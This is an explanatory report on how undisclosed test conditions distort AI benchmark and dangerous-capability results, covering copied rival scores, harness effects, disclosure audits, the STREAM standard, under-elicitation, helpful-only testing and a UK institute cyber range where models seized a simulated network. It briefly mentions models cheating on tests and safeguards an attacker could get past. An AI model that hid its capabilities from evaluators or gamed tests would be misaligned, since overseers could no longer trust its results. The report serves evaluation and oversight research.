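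But the policy made an exception for coding and agentic benchmarks, where Meta used rivals' own scores and ran its own tests only when there were none. Harnesses differ most on these benchmarks, so the more generous rule did not apply where it was most needed. Meta also acknowledged that its setup might not show other companies' models at their best. For Muse Spark 1.3, according to Tenten, Meta chose the highest comparable value from its own tests, official leaderboards and developers' reports. The requirement that values be comparable may explain why Meta did not use Anthropic's higher OSWorld 2.0 score for Opus 5. Leaving that score out was reasonable if Meta had run the unrepaired tasks.

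Google relies more on scores copied from other sources. Google DeepMind's evaluation note for an earlier model, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, used rivals' self-reported scores by default, and Google ran its own tests where no such scores or leaderboard results existed. Marie found the same default in the methodology for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with exceptions for several benchmarks. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores came from those benchmarks' leaderboards, and scores on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, came from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Under this policy, rivals' scores reflect their own tuning, but a single table mixes results from many different test setups.

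Copying competitors' scores into a release table doesn't always make a company's own model look better. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, OpenAI listed 57.2% for Astra, its new model, beside Anthropic's 65.0% for Fable 5.1. Astra's was the lowest of the four scores in that row, though the tools may have differed.

HealthBench Professional, a set of conversations written by doctors, shows the trade-off between copying a competitor's published score and rerunning the test. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and graded them with GPT-5.4, while Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as the grader. After both companies adjusted for answer length, Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% in OpenAI's test and 62.1% in Anthropic's. Astra's 63.4% is therefore 5.3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table, but would be only 1.3 points ahead if OpenAI had copied Anthropic's number. The smaller lead isn't necessarily more accurate,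 because it would compare scores from two different graders. All three Claude models that both companies tested scored 2 to 4 points lower in OpenAI's test, so that test may simply have been stricter, in which case rerunning it gave the better comparison.

An independent leaderboard is often a good compromise, but its scores can't always be mixed with a developer's own. On Toolathlon, Anthropic measured Opus 4.8 at 79.9%, while the public leaderboard gives it 76.2%. Anthropic traced the gap to attempts in which the leaderboard's harness produced no output, which the leaderboard counted as failures. A rival that reran such attempts for its own model but copied Opus 4.8's score from the leaderboard would gain several points without having a better model.

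Buyers use whole systems, so they should look for agent-system scores measured with safeguards on. Zeeb considers 55.8% the honest Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for anyone buying Fable 5.1, since most customers can't get Mythos. That seems right if the customer's setup handles blocked requests the way the test did. Under the API rules Anthropic described for Fable 5, when a request is blocked, an app user gets an answer from Opus, but a developer who hasn't turned on fallback gets a refusal. For that developer, Vals AI's 79.03% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a better guide than 85.02%.

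## What published reports leave out, and formats for disclosing it

Several studies in 2026 counted how often reports omit test conditions. They covered benchmark papers, model reports and public collections of results, and each defined a complete report differently, so their rates can't be averaged.

### Twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight test agents, and four are older static tests in which a model only answers questions. A single auditor read each paper and its public code repository and graded five fields, giving each field 1 if the paper disclosed it, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not. A paper's score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply to it.

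| Field | Eight agent papers | Four static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity (version, subset, grader) | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings (model, sampling, date) | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and none identified its test environment by a digest, a fingerprint computed from a container's contents. Several gave only a tag, a label that the maintainers can later move to a different container.

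The gap between the two groups is probably smaller than it looks. The cost grades seem inconsistent. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero, although its paper also reports training compute for one model. If MBPP had got zero too, the static average would fall from 0.66 to 0.59. For two agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had only the abstract and the repository, and may have missed details in the full papers. Dropping the harness field, which applies only to agent papers, would not narrow the gap, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly blame that field. The agent average would fall slightly, to 0.36.

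The audit also reveals little about how developers later report scores on these benchmarks. SWE-bench scored just 0.20, partly because its original tests had no agent harness to describe.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers. Every zero came from an omission, so they recommend that harnesses write out the test conditions automatically. They expect less from stricter peer review, since reviewers would have to notice missing information.

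### Forty model reports

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, studied 40 technical reports that developers published with open-weight models, drawn at random from 64 linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. In eight reports, the developers reran all the models they compared against under one setup. In 22, they took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. The study recorded no statement about copying in the other ten.

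Türkoğlu's method required a quotation from the report for every finding, so the 22 reports must contain some sign of the copied scores, and the copying was not necessarily hidden. The ten reports with no disclosure are the clearer gap.

Two language models from different companies coded the reports, a script checked their quotations, and a third model settled disagreements. No human has checked the results. The two coders agreed about reruns in 85% of the reports and about copying in 82%, so the counts could be off by a few. The sample also leaves out closed models such as Claude and Gemini. Four of the 12 reports from 2025 and 2026 reran every rival, compared with four of the 28 earlier ones. That may be an improvement, but the numbers are too small to tell.

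Türkoğlu also found that only four of the 40 reports mention training the model more than once. This count does not cover repeated runs of a benchmark.

### A hundred thousand collected results

The largest survey is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system that gathers published scores and shows readers which test conditions are unreported. At the time of the survey, the system held 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the main text).

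They sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each for a minimal set of settings. For ordinary tests, the set is the temperature and maximum output length, and for agentic tests it adds an evaluation plan and limits. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, while the plan and limits were missing from every agentic result. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers disclosed 0.0%.

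These rates describe the collection, which may lack details that developers published elsewhere. The run data come from *Every Eval Ever*, a shared format and database that volunteers fill from leaderboards, papers and test logs. The database may omit a setting that appears only in a footnote or a separate methodology note. Kimi's developer, for example, publishes the sampling settings for each benchmark, so the 0.0% rate for developers may partly reflect how the data were gathered.

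The survey's figure for benchmark documentation has a similar problem, because it mostly reflects description cards missing from the collection. The median benchmark had three of its 28 documentation fields filled (10.7%), but the system had found a card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for the rest.

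For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 points in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are due to chance, which the 5-point threshold does not account for. Others may come from confusing two tests or two models, since the name-matching software correctly matched only 77.4% of a sample of benchmark names. One example in the paper is Llama 3.2, which has scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on the exam-style test MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two scores may not belong to the same model.

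*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case. The older LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and the difference came from the evaluation software.

### Benchmarks missing from announcements

A developer can also leave out a whole benchmark. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

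Developers probably run more tests than they announce, and readers can't tell whether a model did badly on a missing benchmark or was never tested on it. Suppose a model is as good as its rival and the developer runs 20 benchmarks. The model will lead on about ten of them by chance, and a table of only those ten would show it winning every row, even if every score were accurate and its test conditions fully described.

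The variety could have causes other than selective reporting. The releases include image, audio and video models, which need different tests. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, where developers often report more results than in the announcement.

### Ranking the gaps

The table ranks the missing conditions by how much they can change a score and how often reports omit them. Most of the effect sizes come from earlier sections.

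| Rank | Condition | Effect on scores | How often it is missing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | Median of 8.6 points between a model's best and worst harness on office tasks; 34 points with a poorly suited harness | None of 8 agent papers describes it fully | Strong on size, thin on frequency |
| 2 | Attempts and feedback | 7.5 to 25 points from resubmitting with oracle feedback | 46% of 61 sources omit the number of submissions | One large study |
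| 3 | Token and time limits | 0.3 to 12 points from a larger token budget | 69% omit the token budget, 77% the time limit | The same study |
| 4 | Source of rivals' scores | 23 points between two tables for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 10 of 40 reports don't say whether they copied scores | Thin: one benchmark, cause unknown |
| 5 | Number of runs and error bars | 2 to 6 points between the best and worst of ten runs | 84% of over 400 benchmark papers give no statistics | Strong |
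| 6 | Provider and sampling settings | 40 points between hosts of one model | 94% of collected results lack the temperature; no count for providers | Thin: the test counted errors as wrong answers |
| 7 | Grader | About 11 points at the estimated error rates for SWE-bench Pro | No count | Thin: 30 tasks |
| 8 | Fallback | 1 to 12 points on four benchmarks | No count | Thin: one model |
| 9 | Machine limits | 6 points on Terminal-Bench | No count for memory limits | Thin: mostly one benchmark |
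| 10 | Subset | At most the share of tasks missing, often 2 to 5 points on SWE-bench Verified | 7 of 8 agent papers identify the tasks, version or grader only in part | Strong on size, thin on frequency |

The order of the rows is a judgement, because most of the effects can't be compared. Some are averages and others are the largest gap anyone found, and they come from different models and benchmarks. Rows 2 and 3 are the clearest exception, because the UK AI Security Institute measured both effects on the same models and tasks and found that resubmission with feedback usually helped more. Typical effects are probably smaller than the ones listed here, because researchers are more likely to study and publish conditions that make a large difference.

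The harness ranks first because many separate studies found that it has large effects, and because it is hard to describe fully. The provider ranks lower because its 40-point gap comes from a single new model. Subsets rank last because a reader who knows how many tasks were run can put a firm limit on the error.

Leaving out a condition also does no harm if everyone uses roughly the same setting. Reports rarely give the temperature, for instance, but developers' scores on GPQA Diamond matched independent runs.

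### What the proposed formats record

Moghadasi and Ghaderi turned their five fields into a short file that a harness can write after each run. Evaluation Cards combines the run data from *Every Eval Ever* with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card with seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Some formats have a special purpose, such as STREAM for dangerous-capability tests, and there is also government guidance, such as NIST AI 800-2.

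| Condition | Five-field file | Evaluation Cards | Harness Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, provider, sampling, date | Name, host, sampling; date optional | Not covered |
| Tasks | Version, subset, number of tasks | Dataset; list of tasks optional | Not covered |
| Harness | Name, version, prompt, tools | Software and version; plan for agents | Tools, memory, agent loop, retries, checks, permissions |
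| Runs and attempts | Passes per task | Metric settings, such as k in pass@k; standard error optional | Retry rules only |
| Limits | Steps and output length | Output length; limits for agents | Steps, time and context size |
| Machine | Container digest | Sandbox settings, no hardware | Runtime, file and network access |
| Grader | Version | Metric and any judging model | How the harness checks answers |
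| Cost and failures | Tokens, price, time, count of each failure type | Logs for each task, optional | Which logs exist |
| Who ran the test | Not covered | Developer or outsider | Not covered |

The Harness Card describes the harness far better than the other formats do. For the most elaborate harness in their experiment, Zhang and colleagues list a limit of 50 steps and 120 seconds per step, a context of 32,000 tokens, three retries after a tool failure, and a rollback of up to three saved states. Readers couldn't learn any of this from a name such as "SWE-agent". But the card leaves out the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Zhang and colleagues' example also names a "Docker SWE-bench runner" without a digest, so it would earn only partial credit for the harness in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit.

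Evaluation Cards has the broadest scope but the fewest requirements. *Every Eval Ever* accepts incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results, so a valid record can be nearly empty. It also keeps conflicting scores side by side, which makes it useful for finding disagreements.

Even with all three formats filled in, a reader could not fully reproduce many scores. A developer may change or withdraw a closed model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash of the system prompt in place of its text, which lets readers check whether two tests used the same prompt but not recover the prompt itself. The documentation may also disagree with the code. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, records separately what each benchmark's documentation states and what its released software does. Where these were incomplete or inconsistent,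 the auditors had to choose a setting themselves.

### A complete record for an invented score

This record describes an invented model, Larch 2, tested on an invented coding benchmark, PatchYard. It combines the three formats and adds some entries that none of them requires, such as memory limits and the rule for handling technical errors.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Score | 70.0% (672 of 960 attempts), standard error 3.1 points |
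| Model | Larch 2, high effort, default sampling, through the developer's own API, 5–8 October 2026 |
| Tester | The developer |
| Tasks | 192 of the 200 in PatchYard 1.2; the other 8 need internet access; the developer published the list before the first run |
| Runs and attempts | 5 runs, one attempt per task in each, no feedback from the hidden tests |
| Results by task | 118 tasks solved in all 5 runs, 12 in four, 4 in three, 6 in two, 10 in one, 42 in none |
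| Harness | PlainLoop 0.9, unmodified; published prompt; command line and file editor; summarises old steps beyond 150,000 tokens |
| Configurations tried | 3, on 40 separate practice tasks |
| Limits per attempt | 8 million tokens, including cached ones; 3 hours, excluding waits for the API |
| Machine | Published container digest; 8 GB of memory reserved, 24 GB ceiling; no network |
| Grader | The test programs of version 1.2; no judging model |
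| Technical errors | One rerun after an API error, before grading; a second error counts as a failure |
| Fallback | None; refusals count as failures |
| Failed attempts | 226 wrong repairs, 41 at the token limit, 7 at the time limit, 6 out of memory, 5 refusals, 3 API errors |
| Cost | 2.0 billion tokens, $1,440 |
| Rivals' scores | None copied |
| Logs | Pass or fail for every attempt |

The date of the task list shows that the developer did not drop tasks after seeing the results. Golev drew 50 tasks before any run and removed none afterwards, which gives a similar assurance.

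Now suppose a rival announces that its model, Osier 4, scored 76% on PatchYard, and a journalist concludes that Osier is 6 points better at coding. According to its record, Osier ran all 200 tasks in its developer's own harness, with 30 million tokens per attempt. A task counted as solved if any of three separate attempts passed.

The entry for attempts is enough to reject the article's claim, because it compares Larch's pass@1 with Osier's pass@3. The results by task let a reader estimate Larch's pass@3 with the standard formula. A task solved in at least three of the five runs counts 1, a task solved twice 0.9, and a task solved once 0.6. That gives

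(134 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.6 × 10) / 192 = 75.7%.

The 6-point lead shrinks to 0.3 points. The entry for tasks adds more uncertainty, because Larch's pass@3 on all 200 tasks could be anywhere from 72.7% to 76.7%. The harnesses and token budgets also differ, and no formula can correct for that. The reader can't tell from these scores which model is better, or whether they are equally good.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) gives a general rule for such cases. Two scores are directly comparable only if they measure the same thing, define the system under test in the same way, and come from compatible conditions. Even a comparison of Larch and Osier as products, each in its own harness, would need matching rules outside the harnesses, including the number of attempts.

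### Objections to disclosure

Most of the entries in records like this already exist in the test's settings and logs, which limits the extra work for evaluators. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers test tools for agents, notes that authors can report most items on its checklist from runs they already perform. Moghadasi and Ghaderi patched two open-source harnesses, with about 30 lines of code each, to save a record after every run.

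Automatic records work only if the software exposes the information. Golev could not separate the tokens that one harness read from those it wrote, because the harness reported only a total. Repeated runs and tests in a second harness also cost money that a small team may not have, but the team can still state that it ran the benchmark once.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold some entries. A company may have spent months on its harness and prompts, and publishing them would help competitors. But the number of attempts, the list of tasks, the token budget and the version of the grader reveal little about how a product works. A developer can also keep its harness private and publish a second score from a standard one. Türkoğlu suggests naming whatever a report withholds about a model's training, so that readers know what they can't check, a practice that would also suit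 test conditions.

Detailed logs can also leak test items into training data. A list of task numbers with a pass or fail for each attempt avoids most of this risk and is enough for paired comparisons, calculating pass@k and matching subsets. Finding a faulty grader or a model that cheated, however, requires reading the answers. Fuller logs are more useful when a benchmark's tasks are already public. *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, published the files from every agent's attempt at every task, so an outsider can repeat its audit of seven agents without rerunning them, for about $650 in judging-model fees.

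The last objection, that disclosure doesn't make test conditions equal, is correct. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop developers from picking a favorable harness. If a developer tries ten equally good harnesses once each on the same tasks and reports the best result, a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs will make the reported score about 2.3 points too high on average, even if the record describes the chosen harness perfectly. Reporting the number of configurations tried would reveal this, but none of the three formats includes it. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a plan registered before the test, but the field was empty for every benchmark in the survey.

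Rerunning the models in a standard harness removes this kind of selection if someone other than the developer chooses the harness. The harness may still suit some models better than others, so a rerun supplements the developer's score without replacing it.

Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a complete record in their system, Evaluation Cards, as proof of a good evaluation, even though such a record can describe a badly designed test. The system therefore shows which fields are missing but gives no grades or pass marks.

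## Missing test conditions in dangerous-capability reports

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers publish the results in their model reports and use them to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be. The results depend on the same test conditions as ordinary benchmark scores. In a launch table, the main concern is unstated help that inflates the score, such as extra attempts or a well-tuned harness. But a low score is reassuring in a safety report, so readers there have to watch for anything that kept the model from showing what it can do, such as a small token budget or a clumsy harness.

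Under-elicitation means putting too little effort into drawing out a model's best performance. It needn't be deliberate. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that developers often run and review these tests under intense time pressure. Developers also gain little from finding a better harness for a test they would prefer their model to fail.

In its report on o3, OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training or longer runs might have produced higher scores. A lower bound can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

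### Ruling out a capability

Developers rule out a capability when they conclude from a test that the model doesn't have it. How much a failed test proves depends on how likely a capable model would have been to pass. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and d the probability that the test would detect it. If a model without the capability always fails, then after a failure

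P(capable | failed) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

With p at 30%, a negative result on a test that detects 95% of capable models reduces the probability to 2%, while a negative result on a weak test that detects 40% reduces it only to 20%. Running the weak test many more times may not help much, because a missing tool or a token budget that is too small will affect every run in the same way. The budget can easily be too small, since the UK study of inference compute found hacking scores still rising at 50 million tokens.

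OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of o3 and o4-mini show how hard it is to rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI gave each model 30 unaided tries at attacking a simulated online shop, and none succeeded. A result of 0 out of 30 is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 11% per try. At that rate, an attacker with 12 tries would succeed at least once about three times in four. The 11% figure is the most pessimistic reading of the data, and the true rate was probably much lower.

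OpenAI also gave the models hacking puzzles, and o3 solved 59% of the professional-level ones within 12 attempts. OpenAI concluded that neither model had succeeded "sufficiently" on these puzzles to reach its High risk level. It mentions thresholds but doesn't publish them, so readers can't tell whether 59% was close to the threshold or far below it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work. For its o3 report in April 2025, OpenAI used an early set of 350 questions and had models choose a single answer to each. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where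 a model has to identify all the correct answers to a question, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

The easier format raised both scores and hid the gap between them. Requiring every answer in a set to be correct can magnify small differences in knowledge. Suppose each question has five statements to judge true or false. A model that judges each one correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right on 35% of the questions. At 85% per statement, it gets all five right on 44%, so a 4-point improvement on single statements becomes a 9-point improvement on the test.

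Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may be saturated. A score of 59% seems low for that, unless many questions are ambiguous in that format. Chance may also have contributed. With 350 questions and no per-question results, the difference between two scores of 59% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 9-point gap in the harder format has a similar margin if that version has about as many questions. A real lead of 2 to 7 points in both formats would therefore fit all four scores.

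OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not warn readers how the format might affect the comparison. It did give such a warning for another test, ProtocolQA, where it turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions to make them harder and more realistic. It also had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them, which gave readers a human score for comparison.

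Human scores can mislead in the same way if people and models take different versions of a test. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to a chart from Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report, because the original chart had none. In their version, Gemini beats the experts on three of six tests and may match them on the others. But they note that the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison is too favourable to the model.

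### STREAM and three reports from spring 2025

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to write STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which results would rule the capability in or out |
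| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions and the scoring method |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version and the safeguards active during the test |
| Performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Human or other baseline | 5 | How people did, and how their test differed from the model's |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

STREAM rates how well a report describes a test, so a poor test can still get full marks. When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent organisation and publish a statement from it.

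Reed and colleagues applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria rather than the standard's 28, probably because some are alternatives. For instance, three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones. For each criterion, they took the best example from any of the three reports. On that generous measure, the developers fully met eight criteria, partly met eight and did not meet seven. The unmet criteria include a sample question, a full account of elicitation and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Outsiders need the last two to judge how strong a rule-out test was.

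Individual tests did worse than the combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-described test met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The companies could easily close some gaps by copying a competitor's reporting. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

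All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, and they accept that others might grade some items differently. They sent their assessments to the developers for comment before finalising them. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report from that spring would probably have done worse. The reports predate STREAM, so the results can't show whether developers have adopted it.

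### Elicitation that outsiders can't check

Critics in 2025 also objected to developers' conclusions. OpenAI's o3 scored above the human average on a virology test and above the 80th percentile of PhD experts on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was close to but below its High level for biological risk, and did not explain which results led to that conclusion. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant.

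The critics also had evidence of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but the gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

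One reply defended very high thresholds because the tests are short and don't require a model to remember or learn much over a long project. A high score would therefore exaggerate real-world usefulness, and under-elicitation would matter less. That may well have been true of some tests, but a developer who holds this view can say so and name the result that would change its mind. The argument also doesn't explain why Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were classified differently. Another commenter agreed with the critics, reported using Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws, and blamed low cybersecurity scores on evaluators who didn't know how to use the model.

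In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation. It found information from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and wrote "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The detail from the first three was uneven. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts in its cybersecurity tests (10 to 50) and the length and number of its machine-learning runs. OpenAI listed extra training, harnesses and prompts for GPT-5 but did not specify which tests used each of them.

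Outside evaluators now provide good examples of fuller reporting. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on its earlier simulated network, The Last Ones, it reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. It also plotted progress against tokens used and marked where the number of runs fell. SecureBio now states the answer format, the reasoning setting and which of two pre-release versions of a model it tested. Governments have also begun to agree on what to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance that Canada's industry department (ISED) hosts for a group of national AI institutes, lists the system's configuration and the uncertainty of the results among the details to share. Reed and colleagues had the impression that developers' own reports were becoming more detailed, but they did not measure this.

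### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

A test can also miss a capability because of a fault in its software or settings. In September 2026, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* presented an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. The researchers ran 10 models through the original test software and then through a common harness that kept the questions and answers but standardised the settings. A single fault could change a score by more than 80 points.

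| Fault in the test | Model | Score with the fault | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers limited to 5 tokens, though the host required at least 16 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Output cut off at the first line break | Qwen3.6 | 0% | 85.9% |
| Unreadable answers left out of the total | Gemma-4 | 100% | 70.9% |

In the first case, every request to GPT-5.4 failed, and the 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match correct answers. A safety team that trusted the score would have concluded that the model lacked knowledge it clearly had. The third case is a false alarm because Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and the software scored it 100% by ignoring the other 998. Counting those as wrong would give 0.2%, an even less accurate measure of what the model knows.

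The common harness also changed the rankings. Of the 10 models, all but GPT-5.4 moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a 100-question benchmark, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, and all four models built specially for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. On SecEval, another benchmark, the two rankings were almost unrelated. The choice of questions is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, each shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

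Leaving unreadable answers out of the total was a widespread problem. On a task where models rate the severity of software flaws, it raised the scores of nine of the 10 models, and counting those answers as completely wrong lowered the nine scores by a median of 55.9 points. The other two faults in the table each affected only one model, and some faults typically had small effects. Changing how the software extracted answers from the text, for example, moved the median affected model's score by only 1.3 points. Some of the common harness's settings are also debatable, so its rankings aren't necessarily right. The benchmarks consist of questions about cybersecurity and don't test whether a model can carry out an attack. Still, the audit shows why the raw answers behind a surprisingly low score need checking before anyone treats it as reassuring. Readers can seldom do this themselves. The researchers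 could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they examined from the documentation alone.

### Scores with and without safeguards

Many released models refuse dangerous requests, so a test with those safeguards on measures ability and refusal together. Suppose one model could answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 90% of them, while another could answer 10% and refuses 20%. If the refusals are unrelated to difficulty, both score 8%. Anyone who got past the safeguards would get correct answers to 80% of the questions from the first model and only 10% from the second.

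Evaluators can separate inability from refusal by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer trains to answer even unsafe requests. In OpenAI's long-form questions about biological risk, the helpful-only version of o3 scored above 20% in all five categories, while the versions intended for release refused every question about operational planning. The helpful-only scores show what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the refusals show how it responds when they work. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to bypass requires a separate test.

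*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with four older models. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on weapons-related chemistry questions that were mild enough to avoid refusals. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have made the two models look equally risky. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the chemistry scores are only a substitute for a helpful-only test.

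For a model with public weights, the score without safeguards deserves the most attention, because users can train the refusals away. For a hosted model, readers need scores with and without safeguards, but developers haven't always provided both. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI gave both for o1, while Anthropic reported only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) reports that only two of seven developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had tested a helpful-only version. Two others mentioned no such version, and three reported no dangerous-capability tests at all.

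### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gives an unusually full account of its test conditions. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. The institute spent five months building it as a well-defended company network and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

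Most of these conditions come from the account in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Condition | What it means for the result |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | It measures ability, and doesn't show how the public versions respond |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms | It doesn't show that a model could evade a security team |
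| A setup error gave the models access to internal systems, though no login details | It doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside |
| One security feature was off, and the software lacked the latest updates | A fully updated network might have held out |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | It is a weak guide to most large companies |
| The only goal was one administrator credential | It doesn't show that the models could steal data or cause damage |
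| No human helped, and better harnesses or larger budgets were possible | The models may be capable of more than they showed |

All but the last of these conditions could make the result look more alarming than a real attack would be, while the last could make it look less alarming. Both errors can occur in the same test, because what a model can do is different from what an attacker could achieve with it. The institute believes the models' abilities probably exceed what it reported, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

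The setup error affects the claim most. If it had not been disclosed, readers would assume that the models had broken into the network from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute, which describes the actual starting point as "assumed compromise". The result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the models can extend an intrusion once they can reach internal systems. The error affects the comparison between models less. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error can't explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded. The next version of the range will test both starting positions.

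The absence of defenders matters partly because the attacks were slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, which would give an alert security team time to notice. But many organisations don't have such a team. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks unaided. He also stressed that the test does not prove AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

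The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* explains that the estimate uses OpenAI's prices on 17 November and leaves out the cost of the computers that hosted the network. That omission is reasonable because an attacker wouldn't pay for the target's computers, but a real attacker would have other costs, such as getting the initial access. Failed runs also raise the cost of each success. On a harder network where one run in four succeeded, a success would cost roughly as much as four runs, or about $670 if each run still cost $168.

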